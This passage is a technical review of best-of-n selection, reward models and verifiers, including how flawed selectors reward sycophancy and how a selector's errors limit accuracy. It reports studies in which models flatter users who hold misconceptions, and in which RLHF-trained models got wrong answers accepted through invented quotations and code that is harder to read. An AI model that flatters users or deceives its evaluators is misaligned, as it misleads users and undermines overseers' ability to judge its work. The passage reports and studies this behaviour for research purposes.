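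A rubric's wording conveys the overseer's preferences, but it can also introduce errors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values that would make a judge favor agreement and picked 20, including empathy and social harmony. They trained one small model on scores from rubrics that emphasized these values, and another on scores from rubrics that played them down. After 1,000 training steps, the first agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so while this is evidence that a badly chosen criterion can do harm, a typical rubric may do none.

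Unit tests and proof checkers don't model anyone's preferences. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out that errors by these selectors have a different meaning from errors by a reward model. A test suite that accepts wrong programs was badly specified, but a reward model that favors agreement may be reproducing its training data perfectly.

A check can also measure correctness well but model the overseer poorly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, wanted a stand-in for people who judge programs under time pressure. Their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with whether a program passed the two easiest tests of a programming benchmark, but only 0.49 with whether it passed the full set of about 34 tests per problem. The correlation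 between two human evaluators was 0.63, so the two-test check predicted one evaluator's verdicts nearly as well as another evaluator would, and it would miss bugs that the evaluator would miss too.

### Do people's choices teach flattery?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons, in terms of 23 features. They then used the features to predict which reply the annotators preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. The effects were modest, with each feature changing the probability by at most about six percentage points, and truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred.

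They also tested the selector that Anthropic had used to train its assistant Claude 2. That selector had been trained partly on these data. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. The selector scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. This was a hard test, because the agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts according to a similar selector, and the correction gave no reasons. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

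Sharma and colleagues found that the same selector chose truthful replies more often when they put a user's request for truthful answers, and the assistant's acceptance, before the conversation. The selector therefore had some ability to tell truthful replies from sycophantic ones that it did not use by default. Without the request, it picked a sycophantic reply for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions when choosing among 4,096 replies from a model told to flatter. A perfect selector would have done so for about 25%, presumably because some sets held no truthful reply.

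Annotators' preference for flattery appears limited and varies between datasets. In three sets of human comparisons, Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in data from Chatbot Arena (a public site where users compare two models' replies) and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. In all three, the most common result was a tie.

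The agreement was often justified. For valid factual claims, the difference was about 14 points in the first two datasets. When the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena users favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one. This may be because Chatbot Arena users judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that selectors become more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and labels the replies, because that person may share the misconception, but they did not test this.

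A selector can learn to favor agreement with the user even when the agreement rewarded in training was correct. If most users in the training data are right, the selector can predict most of the labels by rewarding agreement, without learning to check whether the user is right.

### Evaluators who accept wrong answers

The overseer's judgment may also get worse as models learn what she approves of. Wen and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning and had people judge answers from before and after the training. In the reading task, 35 evaluators saw a long story and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about the story was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. The selectors for the reading task were two reward models,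 one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. The selector for the programming task was the check with two easy tests.

| Task and selector | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
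| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't being lazy. Before the training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After it, some wrong programs passed every test, and the code was harder to read. In the reading task, the trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented quotations and more consistent arguments.

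Later work casts doubt on how far these numbers generalize. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models in the reading task saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. The model being trained saw so little of each story that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. On those questions it had to guess, and the reward models could only reward how convincing the guess sounded. The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier research had not seen the full story either, but those judges had other aids.

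Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full stories, used a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned to do little better than guess. So the missing text explains most of the difference in accuracy. Even with the cuts, though, accuracy did not fall as it had with the original setup.

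They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The evaluators in the original experiment did accept more wrong answers, but its reading results come from a selector that lacked the information needed to identify true answers, so they don't show that ordinary training on approval has this effect. This criticism applies less to the programming result, although about a third of the problem descriptions were cut there too, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. The programming result also fits Christiano's worry about what an overseer can't see, since the evaluators checked a few cases and the errors were in the others.

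### Why more labels don't correct a consistent error

Suppose the head of support compares an honest reply with a flattering one, and the honest reply is better. If she is merely inattentive and picks the honest reply 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent labels is right 98% of the time. If she instead has a slight weakness for flattery and picks the honest reply only 40% of the time, the majority is right 2% of the time. Collecting more labels corrects for inattention, but it makes the majority more likely to be wrong if she favors flattery.

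Shapira and colleagues prove a general version for an ideal selector, one that is trained on unlimited comparisons and can represent any scores. They assume that the overseer's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The trained selector then reproduces her choice probabilities exactly. If she prefers the flattering reply 60% of the time, the selector scores it log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, above the alternative, and more data from her will not shrink that gap.

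Whether the selector favors agreement overall depends on the average of these log-odds, and a count of wins can be misleading. For example, a flattering reply might beat each of nine vague corrections 60% of the time but beat a tenth, very clear correction only 2% of the time. It would win most of the matchups, but its average log-odds would be slightly negative because the one large loss outweighs the nine small wins. The clear correction would also win a best-of-n selection that included it.

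Shapira and colleagues tested how often real selectors favor replies that agree with a user's error. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer, and for each generated 64 replies that went along with the error and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They scored the corrections higher on most prompts, so an average across all prompts would have hidden the ones where they favored agreement.

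Correcting a consistent error requires information that the existing labels do not contain, which can come from other annotators, from documents that let the overseer check a claim, or from asking annotators a different question. Ziegler and colleagues proposed asking people to describe or correct what is wrong with a summary instead of choosing the best of several flawed ones. People who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that each problem is real.

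## How much does selection help when the selector sometimes accepts bad outputs?

The question is easiest to analyse when every output is either acceptable or unacceptable, such as a reply that states the referral bonus's thirty-day rule correctly or incorrectly, or a program that works or fails. Two theories of this case seem to reach opposite conclusions. In one, even a mediocre selector can bring the error rate as close to zero as the company likes, provided the generator supplies enough candidates. In the other, the success rate cannot rise above a ceiling that may be far below 100%, however many candidates there are. Both theories are mathematically sound, but they assume different kinds of selector.

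### Selectors that rank the candidates

The optimistic result comes from Farinhas and colleagues, who compare a generate-and-rerank system to a noisy communication line. A sender can repeat a message so that the receiver gets at least one clean copy, and a generator can write several drafts so that the selector has at least one good draft to find. If a single draft is unacceptable with probability ε, the error rate with n drafts is ε^n for a perfect selector and ε for a random one.

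The Mallows model, a standard statistical model of imperfect rankings, can describe selectors between random and perfect. It assumes that a selector is more likely to produce rankings close to the true ranking of the candidates from best to worst. The distance d from the true ranking is the smallest number of swaps between neighbors needed to turn one ranking into the other, and the probability of a ranking is proportional to e^(−λd). At λ = 0 all rankings are equally likely, so the selector is random. As λ grows, the selector approaches a perfect one.

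Only the top of the ranking matters, because the system returns only one candidate. Under the Mallows model, the probability that the selector's favorite is really the jth best candidate is proportional to e^(−λ(j−1)). With e^(−λ) = 0.5, the selector picks the best candidate about half the time, the second best a quarter of the time, the third best an eighth, and so on. It makes an error only when it goes so far down the true ranking that it passes every acceptable candidate. If a long list has g acceptable candidates, the chance of that is about 0.5^g. Averaging over the possible values of g gives

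P(error) = [(e^(−λ)(1 − ε) + ε)^n − e^(−λn)] / (1 − e^(−λn))

For ε = 0.3 and ten candidates, the imperfect selector's error rate is (0.65^10 − 0.5^10) / (1 − 0.5^10), or about 1.2%. A perfect selector would fail 0.0006% of the time and a random one 30%. The imperfect selector fails about 2,000 times as often as a perfect one, but it still removes 96% of the errors that random selection would make. With twenty candidates, its error rate is 0.02%. When there are already many candidates, each extra one multiplies the error rate by about 0.65, compared with 0.3 for a perfect selector. Farinhas and colleagues describe the imperfect selector as behaving like a perfect one with a worse generator.

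Even if a selector is better than chance, adding candidates may not bring its error rate to zero. In one counterexample, the probability of being picked falls linearly from the best candidate to the worst. If each of ten candidates has a 30% chance of being bad (ε = 0.3), this selector fails 12.8% of the time. As the number of candidates grows, the error rate falls toward ε², or 9%, but never below it. This is about as good as drawing two candidates at random and keeping the better one.

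The two selectors differ in how far down the true ranking they usually pick. The Mallows selector's pick has an average rank of about 2, whether the list has 10 candidates or 1,000. The straight-line selector's pick has an average rank of 4 out of 10, but 334 out of 1,000. It always chooses from the better part of the list, but that part grows with the list and still includes some unacceptable candidates.

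### Candidates that share their faults

These formulas assume that candidates fail independently. But questions vary in difficulty, as the MATH results showed, so candidates for the same question tend to succeed or fail together.

Farinhas and colleagues represent this by letting the probability of an unacceptable draft vary between inputs. They assume it follows a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. The error of a perfect selector then falls only as a power of n, roughly in proportion to n^(−β). With α = 0.3 and β = 0.7, 30% of drafts are still unacceptable on average, but a perfect selector with ten drafts fails on 6.6% of inputs instead of 0.0006%. Almost all of these failures come from inputs on which the generator is nearly always wrong.

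Even when the candidates are not independent, the error goes to zero as their number grows, provided it would do so with independent candidates. This requires the generator to have some chance of success on every input. If the generator can never answer 10% of the questions, no selector can bring the error below 10%.

They also fitted the theory to real systems. In one test, a code model wrote 200 programs for each of 400 short Python problems. The selector ran the programs on one test input and took a majority vote over their outputs. In another, a translation model wrote 50 translations of each of several thousand sentences about COVID-19. The selector was either a learned quality estimator or a rule that picks the translation most similar to the others. The best fits came from a variant of the Mallows model in which large ranking mistakes are more common. The fitted curves predicted the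 selectors' error rates on new data reasonably well. For the code model, β was 0.31, so ten times as many programs would only halve the error of a perfect selector.

The translation test is the weaker of the two because no person judged the translations, and the similarity rule chose among them using the same automatic metric that graded them. A translation counted as unacceptable if it scored below 0.85 on that metric. In both tests, a good fit up to 50 or 200 candidates doesn't show that the error would keep falling towards zero with thousands.

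### Selectors with a fixed false positive rate

Iyengar starts with a selector that accepts or rejects each candidate separately. It accepts a correct candidate with probability τ, the true positive rate, and a wrong one with probability f, the false positive rate. The system returns one of the accepted candidates at random. If the selector accepts none, the system returns nothing, which counts as a failure.

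Suppose a single candidate is correct with probability p. The probability that it is correct and the selector accepts it is a = τp. The probability that the selector accepts it at all is s = a + f(1 − p). With n candidates,

P(success) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

The first factor, a/s, is the selector's precision, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. It doesn't depend on n. The second factor is the probability that the selector accepts at least one candidate, which approaches 1 as n grows. The success rate therefore cannot exceed the selector's precision, however large n is.

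The selector in this example accepts 90% of correct drafts and 10% of wrong ones. The table shows coverage and success for an easier question, where 20% of drafts are correct, and a harder one, where 2% are.

| Number of drafts | 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, p = 0.2 | 20% | 67% | 99% | 100% |
| Success, p = 0.2 | 18% | 54% | 69% | 69% |
| Coverage, p = 0.02 | 2% | 10% | 33% | 87% |
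| Success, p = 0.02 | 2% | 7% | 14% | 16% |

On the easier question, twenty drafts almost always include a correct one, but the company sends a correct reply only 69% of the time. Otherwise it sends a wrong reply or none, and generating more drafts doesn't help. On the harder question, it sends a correct reply at most about 16% of the time.

The ceiling is easier to understand in terms of odds. For p = 0.2, the odds that a draft is correct are 1 to 4. When the selector accepts a draft, the odds rise by a factor of τ/f, which is 9 here, to 9 to 4, or 69%. For p = 0.02, the odds start at 1 to 49 and rise only to 9 to 49. The selector has the same error rates in both cases, but the harder question produces so many wrong drafts that the 10% it accepts outnumber the correct ones. To reach 99% on the easier question, the company would need a selector that accepts only about one in 440 wrong drafts.

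Rejecting correct candidates does less harm when there are many candidates. A selector that never accepts a wrong candidate has a ceiling of 100% even if it rejects most of the correct ones, since the generator can keep trying. Iyengar analysed data from a bug-fixing agent in which a language model rated each proposed fix. With only one attempt per bug, discarding every fix rated below 0.5 lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because there was no second attempt to replace a discarded fix.

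False positives hardly matter when there are few candidates. Iyengar proves that with n candidates and a false positive rate of f, they lower the success rate by at most n × f. With ten candidates and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the loss is at most one percentage point. A developer who tests a selector on only a few candidates may therefore see no sign of the ceiling.

### Why the two theories disagree

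Suppose the number of drafts for the easier question goes from 10 to 1,000. Iyengar's selector now accepts about 260 of them, 180 correct and 80 wrong. It has no further information to choose among them, so the chance of returning a wrong one is the same as with 10 drafts. The Mallows selector still picks one of the best few, which is much harder with 1,000 drafts because the top drafts in a long list differ much less from one another. The Mallows model thus assumes that the selector makes finer distinctions as the list grows, but includes no mechanism for this ability.

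The assumption is stronger than it looks. In the earlier example, the error shrank by a factor of 0.65 per candidate, which is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5. A selector that scores each candidate separately would achieve the same rate if it gave half of all acceptable candidates a score that no unacceptable candidate gets, because it could then fail only if none of the n candidates belonged to that half. So e^(−λ) = 0.5 corresponds to a selector that can identify half of the acceptable outputs with certainty.

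*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory that covers both cases. It uses the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which describes any selector that gives scores. Such a selector can accept every candidate that scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets in more correct candidates but also more wrong ones. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate T against the false positive rate F for every possible threshold. It runs from the lower left, where the threshold is so high that almost nothing passes, to the upper right, where everything does.

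In a long list, the winner nearly always has one of the highest scores the selector ever gives. Only the lower left end of the curve then matters. If the curve starts at zero, the accuracy of best-of-n approaches

T′(0)p / (T′(0)p + 1 − p)

where T′(0) is the slope at the start of the curve. The slope is how many times likelier a correct candidate is than a wrong one to get a top score. This is the same odds calculation as before, with T′(0) in place of τ/f. If some correct candidates score above every wrong one, the curve starts above zero and the accuracy approaches 100%.

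### What small samples reveal about large ones

The next table compares three invented selectors on a question for which 20% of drafts are correct. Given one correct and one wrong draft, each selector picks the correct one 90% of the time if it breaks ties at random. The system always returns a draft, even if the selector would reject all of them.

| Number of drafts | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
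|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 80% of correct drafts above all wrong ones, can't tell the rest apart | 20% | 33% | 60% | 83% | 97% | 100% |
| Accepts 90% of correct drafts and 10% of wrong ones | 20% | 33% | 54% | 66% | 69% | 69% |
| Scores 10% of wrong drafts above all correct ones, ranks the rest correctly | 20% | 33% | 47% | 40% | 19% | 0% |

With two drafts, the selector matters only when exactly one is correct. The three selectors are equally accurate in that case, so they have the same success rate. With 100 drafts, one selector always picks a correct draft, another does so 69% of the time, and the third almost always picks a wrong one. Developers often measure reward models by comparing pairs of replies, but such a test could not have distinguished these selectors.

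Dorner and colleagues prove that, in general, a selector's accuracy with a few candidates doesn't determine its accuracy with many. For any selector whose accuracy would level off below 100%, and any number of candidates tested, there is another selector with almost exactly the same results up to that number whose accuracy later falls to zero, and another whose accuracy rises to 100%. If a higher score always indicates a higher chance of being correct, the ROC curve is concave and more candidates can't make best-of-n worse. But even then, results for small n put no useful upper limit on accuracy at large n.

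The same effect appeared in experiments. Several language models scored a small model's answers to one grade-school math question. The small model was Qwen3-1.7B. Best-of-n accuracy was almost the same with every scorer for up to three candidates, but diverged with more. On the full GSM8K test set of such questions, selectors with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed the same when choosing among few answers, but differed when choosing among more.

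The accuracy is predictable if the whole ROC curve is known. For two or more candidates, the formula is

accuracy = 1 − (1 − p) × n × ∫ ψ(F)^(n−1) dF, with ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))

Here (1 − p)n is the expected number of wrong candidates, and the integral, taken from 0 to 1, is the probability that a given wrong candidate outscores all the others. If a wrong candidate scores higher than all but a share F of the wrong ones, any other candidate scores below it with probability ψ(F), and all n − 1 others do so with probability ψ(F)^(n−1). The formula's predictions closely matched the accuracy on individual questions. But Dorner and colleagues estimated the curves from the same 1,000 answers per question that they used to simulate selection, so the match is stronger evidence for the formula than for anyone's ability to forecast accuracy. Best-of-1,000 accuracy depends on the part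 of the curve covering roughly the top 0.1% of scores, and 1,000 labelled answers contain about one score in that range.

### Rejection sampling

A system can also use rejection sampling, which draws candidates one at a time and returns the first whose score reaches a set threshold. Its accuracy is the selector's precision at that threshold, which is the fraction of accepted candidates that are correct. If each candidate has probability s of being accepted, the system draws 1/s candidates on average.

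For the selector with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, and with 20% of drafts correct, rejection sampling needs 3.8 drafts on average and returns a correct one 69% of the time. Best-of-four uses slightly more drafts but returns a correct one only 49% of the time, and best-of-n would need about twenty drafts to reach 69%. In 30% of cases, the selector would accept none of the four drafts in a fixed batch, and in many others it would accept several when one would have been enough. Rejection sampling avoids both problems because it keeps generating drafts until the selector accepts one, then stops.

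Dorner and colleagues prove that, for any concave ROC curve, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n with the same average number of draws. Both methods approach the same accuracy as the number of draws grows, so rejection sampling's only advantage is that it gets close with fewer draws. In their experiments on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of harder math problems, rejection sampling was more accurate with few draws, and the difference disappeared with more.

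Rejection sampling also has practical drawbacks. The developer sets the threshold and so controls the number of draws only indirectly, and a high threshold can lead to a very long search on a hard question. Best-of-n can generate all its candidates at the same time, while rejection sampling works best generating them one at a time, which makes the customer wait longer.

### Which real selectors fit which theory?

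Proof checkers come closest to matching the optimistic theory. They accept no wrong proofs, so success depends only on whether the generator eventually writes a valid proof that the checker can process.

Unit tests are closer to Iyengar's model. If none of the tests uses an empty list, every program whose only fault is that it crashes on empty lists will pass, and generating more programs won't expose the fault. Language models that give a yes-or-no verdict have the same limitation, and they can have high false positive rates. In Iyengar's data, a judge picked at random from a pool of eight accepted 93% of correct answers on MATH-500 but also 51% of wrong ones, so an acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by only about 1.8. The ceiling, averaged over individual problems, was 72% on MATH-500 and 57% on the science questions of GPQA.

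A finer scale may not remove the ceiling. If a judge rates answers from 0 to 10, a long list will contain many tens, and best-of-n picks one of them at random. As the list grows, its accuracy approaches the share of tens that are correct.

Real false positive rates also vary from task to task. Iyengar found that the public tests accepted no wrong programs for most CodeContests programming problems, but accepted many for a few. With this variation, the average success rate may approach its ceiling slowly, without a clear plateau.

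A majority vote fits neither theory. As the number of candidates grows, the vote settles on the generator's most common answer, so the success rate approaches the share of questions for which that answer is correct. This explains why the majority vote on MATH stayed so far below coverage. It also suggests caution about the good fit that Farinhas and colleagues found for majority voting on code, because a curve heading for zero can look like one about to level off for the first 200 candidates.

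Reward models, which score candidates on a continuous scale, are the hardest to classify. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a comparison of the highest-scoring correct candidate with the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong candidates follow two different normal distributions. For large n, the top-scoring candidate almost always comes from the group with the wider spread, because that group produces more extreme scores. If that is the correct group, accuracy approaches 100%, but the error falls only roughly as a power of n, much more slowly than the exponential decline in the Mallows model. If the wrong candidates have the wider spread, accuracy eventually falls toward zero, even if their average score is lower.

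Yano and colleagues measured the average and spread of the scores that six highly ranked reward models gave to correct and wrong answers, using 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. Correct answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Many of these reward models are therefore good at comparing two typical answers but less reliable among the highest-scoring answers in a long list.

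The same selector can also work well on one subject and badly on another. Iyengar tested a score that combines several weaker selectors. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was correct 86–93% of the time with 4 to 64 candidates, compared with about 81% when judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, it was correct about 43% of the time, worse than with a single judge's verdict (46–49%).

### How many attempts are worth making?

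So far, we have treated returning a wrong output the same as returning nothing. In practice, a wrong output is often worse. For example, a program that passes its tests but fails after release can do more harm than having no program.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took the harm from accepting bad outputs into account in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had language models write programs for HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, until one passed the task's unit tests, then checked that program with a much larger set of tests. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. An incorrect program that also converted decimals to whole numbers passed the unit tests because they contained only whole numbers.

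A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed lost c points, and submitting nothing scored zero. Submitting a program that has passed raises the expected score only if the odds that it is correct are better than c to 1. At c = 4, that means a probability above 80%.

Stroebl and colleagues found that with c = 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama and Code Llama models they examined, even though they did not penalize computation. When the penalty for errors was large enough, the best number was zero.

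The fifth program is no worse than the first, but there is still a best number to try because tasks differ in difficulty. The model solves the easy tasks in the first few attempts, so a program that passes late probably belongs to a hard task, where most programs are wrong. Suppose that half the tasks are easy (50% of programs are correct), half are hard (2% are correct), and the tests pass 90% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones.

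| First program to pass | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is correct | 76% | 68% | 59% | 48% | 38% | 17% |

If a wrong program loses as many points as a correct one earns, the developer should give up after three attempts. If it loses four times as many, even the first attempt lowers the score on average.

The numbers from the experiment are less certain than the mechanism. With more attempts, errors became much more common for Llama-3.1-70B but increased only gradually for the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models. In some settings, the best number of attempts was much higher for these models than for Llama-3.1-70B. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. They also had no data on the value of c in a real company.

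### Can a weak model catch up with a strong one?

Running a small model many times can be cheaper than running a large one once, but the small model may still be less accurate. According to Stroebl and colleagues, resampling can't make up the difference if the large model's accuracy on a single attempt is higher than the small model's accuracy among programs that pass the tests, because that is the highest accuracy the small model can reach with more attempts.

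In tests on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of basic programming tasks, weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those the selector accepted. For several models, accuracy with selection had a ceiling below the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. The wrong programs that were accepted were also harder to read than the correct ones. For example, they followed the requested naming style less often.

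Even if every model's wrong programs were equally likely to pass, a smaller share of a weaker model's passing programs would be correct, because it writes fewer correct programs to begin with. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs that happen to pass. That may also be true, but it isn't needed to explain the pattern.

Suppose all tasks are equally hard and the tests pass every correct program and 10% of wrong ones. If a weak model is right 20% of the time, selecting with these tests can raise its accuracy to at most 71%. That is enough to beat a single attempt by a model that is right 60% of the time, but not by one that is right 80% of the time. The weak model needs fewer than four attempts on average to find a program that passes. Using the same tests would raise the stronger model's accuracy from 80% to 98%.

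The outcome depends as much on the tests as on the models. If the tests accept only 1% of wrong programs, the weak model's ceiling rises to 96%, well above the strong model's single attempt. In the experiments, too, most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. The selector used tests written by people, and Stroebl and colleagues assumed that these tests reject no correct programs. Developers often have no such tests and would need a language model to write them, a case Stroebl and colleagues left open.

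## When does choosing from more candidates make the output worse?

Most replies to customers are neither perfect nor useless, and reward models score them on a continuous scale. With graded scores, the true quality of the chosen draft may keep rising, level off or fall as a company generates more drafts. It can even fall below the average for a single draft. The outcome depends on how the selector's errors relate to the quality of the drafts it scores highest.

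### Independent noise

If the proxy score is again the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and noise each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then the proxy score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft has an average proxy score of about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5. The true score and noise vary equally, so each contributes half of that on average, and the winning draft's true score averages about 1.8.

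| Number of drafts | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score of the winner | 0 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| True score of the winner | 0 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| True score with a perfect selector | 0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 |

The gap between the winner's two scores widens as the number of drafts grows, but more drafts still help.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same gap in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the recommended option tends to turn out worse than estimated. With three equally good options, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error, and with ten, by 1.54. The overestimate is smaller when the options'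 true values differ. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen one by an average of 0.54. The original article gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher, so the analyst overestimates the chosen option by at least as much as the best one. The estimate for the best option is right on average, so the overestimate for the chosen option is at least zero on average.

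Smith and Winkler propose replacing each estimate with the value one should expect after seeing it, which in the example means halving every score. This removes the disappointment, but it doesn't change the order of the scores if they are all equally reliable. The company would send the same reply, with a more realistic estimate of its quality.

### A few very large errors

This result depends on the shape of the noise. Suppose a draft has a proxy score of 6. If true scores and errors are normally distributed, a true score of 3 with an error of 3 is about 8,000 times as likely as an average true score with an error of 6, because probability falls so steeply as values get larger. A very high proxy score therefore nearly always reflects some real quality.

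If the probabilities fall off more slowly, in proportion to e^(−√|x|), an error of 6 on an average draft is almost three times as likely as the even split. The forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* uses this distribution to show that a high total tends to come almost entirely from quality or almost entirely from error. If large errors are more common than equally large differences in quality, the high total will usually come from error.

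Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved theorems about this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. In one of their models, error and quality are independent, and the system accepts only replies whose proxy score exceeds a rising threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed, and sufficiently more so than quality, the expected true score of the accepted replies eventually returns to that of a random reply. If the error's tails are lighter than exponential and quality has no upper limit, the expected true score grows without limit.

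The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for a result that is no worse than not selecting at all. Selection can't do worse than that if the error is independent of quality, because a better reply is at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one.

An example shows how rare, large selector errors affect best-of-n. Suppose the drafts' true scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The selector reports these scores exactly, except that it adds 10 points to one draft in 1,000, regardless of quality.

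| Number of drafts | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score of the winner | 0 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

With 100 drafts, there is a 10% chance that at least one gets the bonus. With 3,000, a few usually do, and the winner is the best of those few. With 10,000, about ten do, so the selector has more drafts to choose from and the output improves again. It recovers because the error has a maximum size. If the error were heavy-tailed, longer lists would keep producing larger errors.

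Kwa and colleagues tested whether two real reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, make errors like this. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores for the chat model's texts looked roughly normal, as did the smaller reward model's scores for random tokens. The distribution of the larger one's scores for random tokens was ambiguous. The researchers also used a program to search for sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring sequence it found was only 1.9 points above the average for the chat model's texts, and the chat model would almost never have written it.

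This suggests that the errors are light-tailed, although the search could cover only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues therefore concluded that the fall in true scores that Gao and colleagues had observed probably happened because the errors depended on quality, not because they were heavy-tailed. But they couldn't rule out that the errors of Gao and colleagues' reward models, which came from OpenAI, had heavier tails than those of the public models.

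### Errors that depend on the draft

It is a strong assumption that the selector's error is independent of true quality. A commenter on the post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* expected the heavy-tail result to hold for best-of-n too, but called independence "pretty unrealistic". Without independence, even light-tailed error can make the output worse as the number of candidates grows.

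Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the selector scores very good and very bad drafts exactly but is unsure about the ones in between. True scores again have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For drafts between −1 and 1, the selector adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2, and for all others it adds none. The noise averages zero at every level of quality, so the selector has no bias. Yet a draft with a proxy score of 2 has an expected true score of 0.87, one with a proxy score of 3 has 0.45, and one with a proxy score of 5 has only 0.33. Drafts that are really worth 5 almost never occur, while an ordinary draft with a lucky error sometimes scores that high. At even higher proxy scores, the expected true score slowly climbs to 1, which is the most an overrated ordinary draft can be worth. (Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but even among ordinary drafts,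 the better ones are likelier to reach an extreme score.)

If the selector were equally noisy about all drafts, a draft with a proxy score of 5 would have an expected true score of 1. Greater accuracy on excellent drafts therefore makes this selector's top-ranked drafts less trustworthy, because excellent drafts no longer get the lucky errors that would let them compete with overrated ones.

The other common cause is a feature that the selector wrongly rewards. Gao and colleagues describe how this could happen with length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the selector may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. Best-of-n then picks answers longer than almost any in the training data, and at those lengths the rule no longer holds. They had seen models trained on such selectors write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

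Suppose a selector ranks customer replies by length alone. Across the shortest 90% of drafts, the true score rises steadily with length from 0 to 9. Across the longest 10%, it falls steadily back to 0 because the extra text makes the answer increasingly hard to find.

| Number of drafts | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score of the winner | 4.5 | 5.7 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 0.9 |

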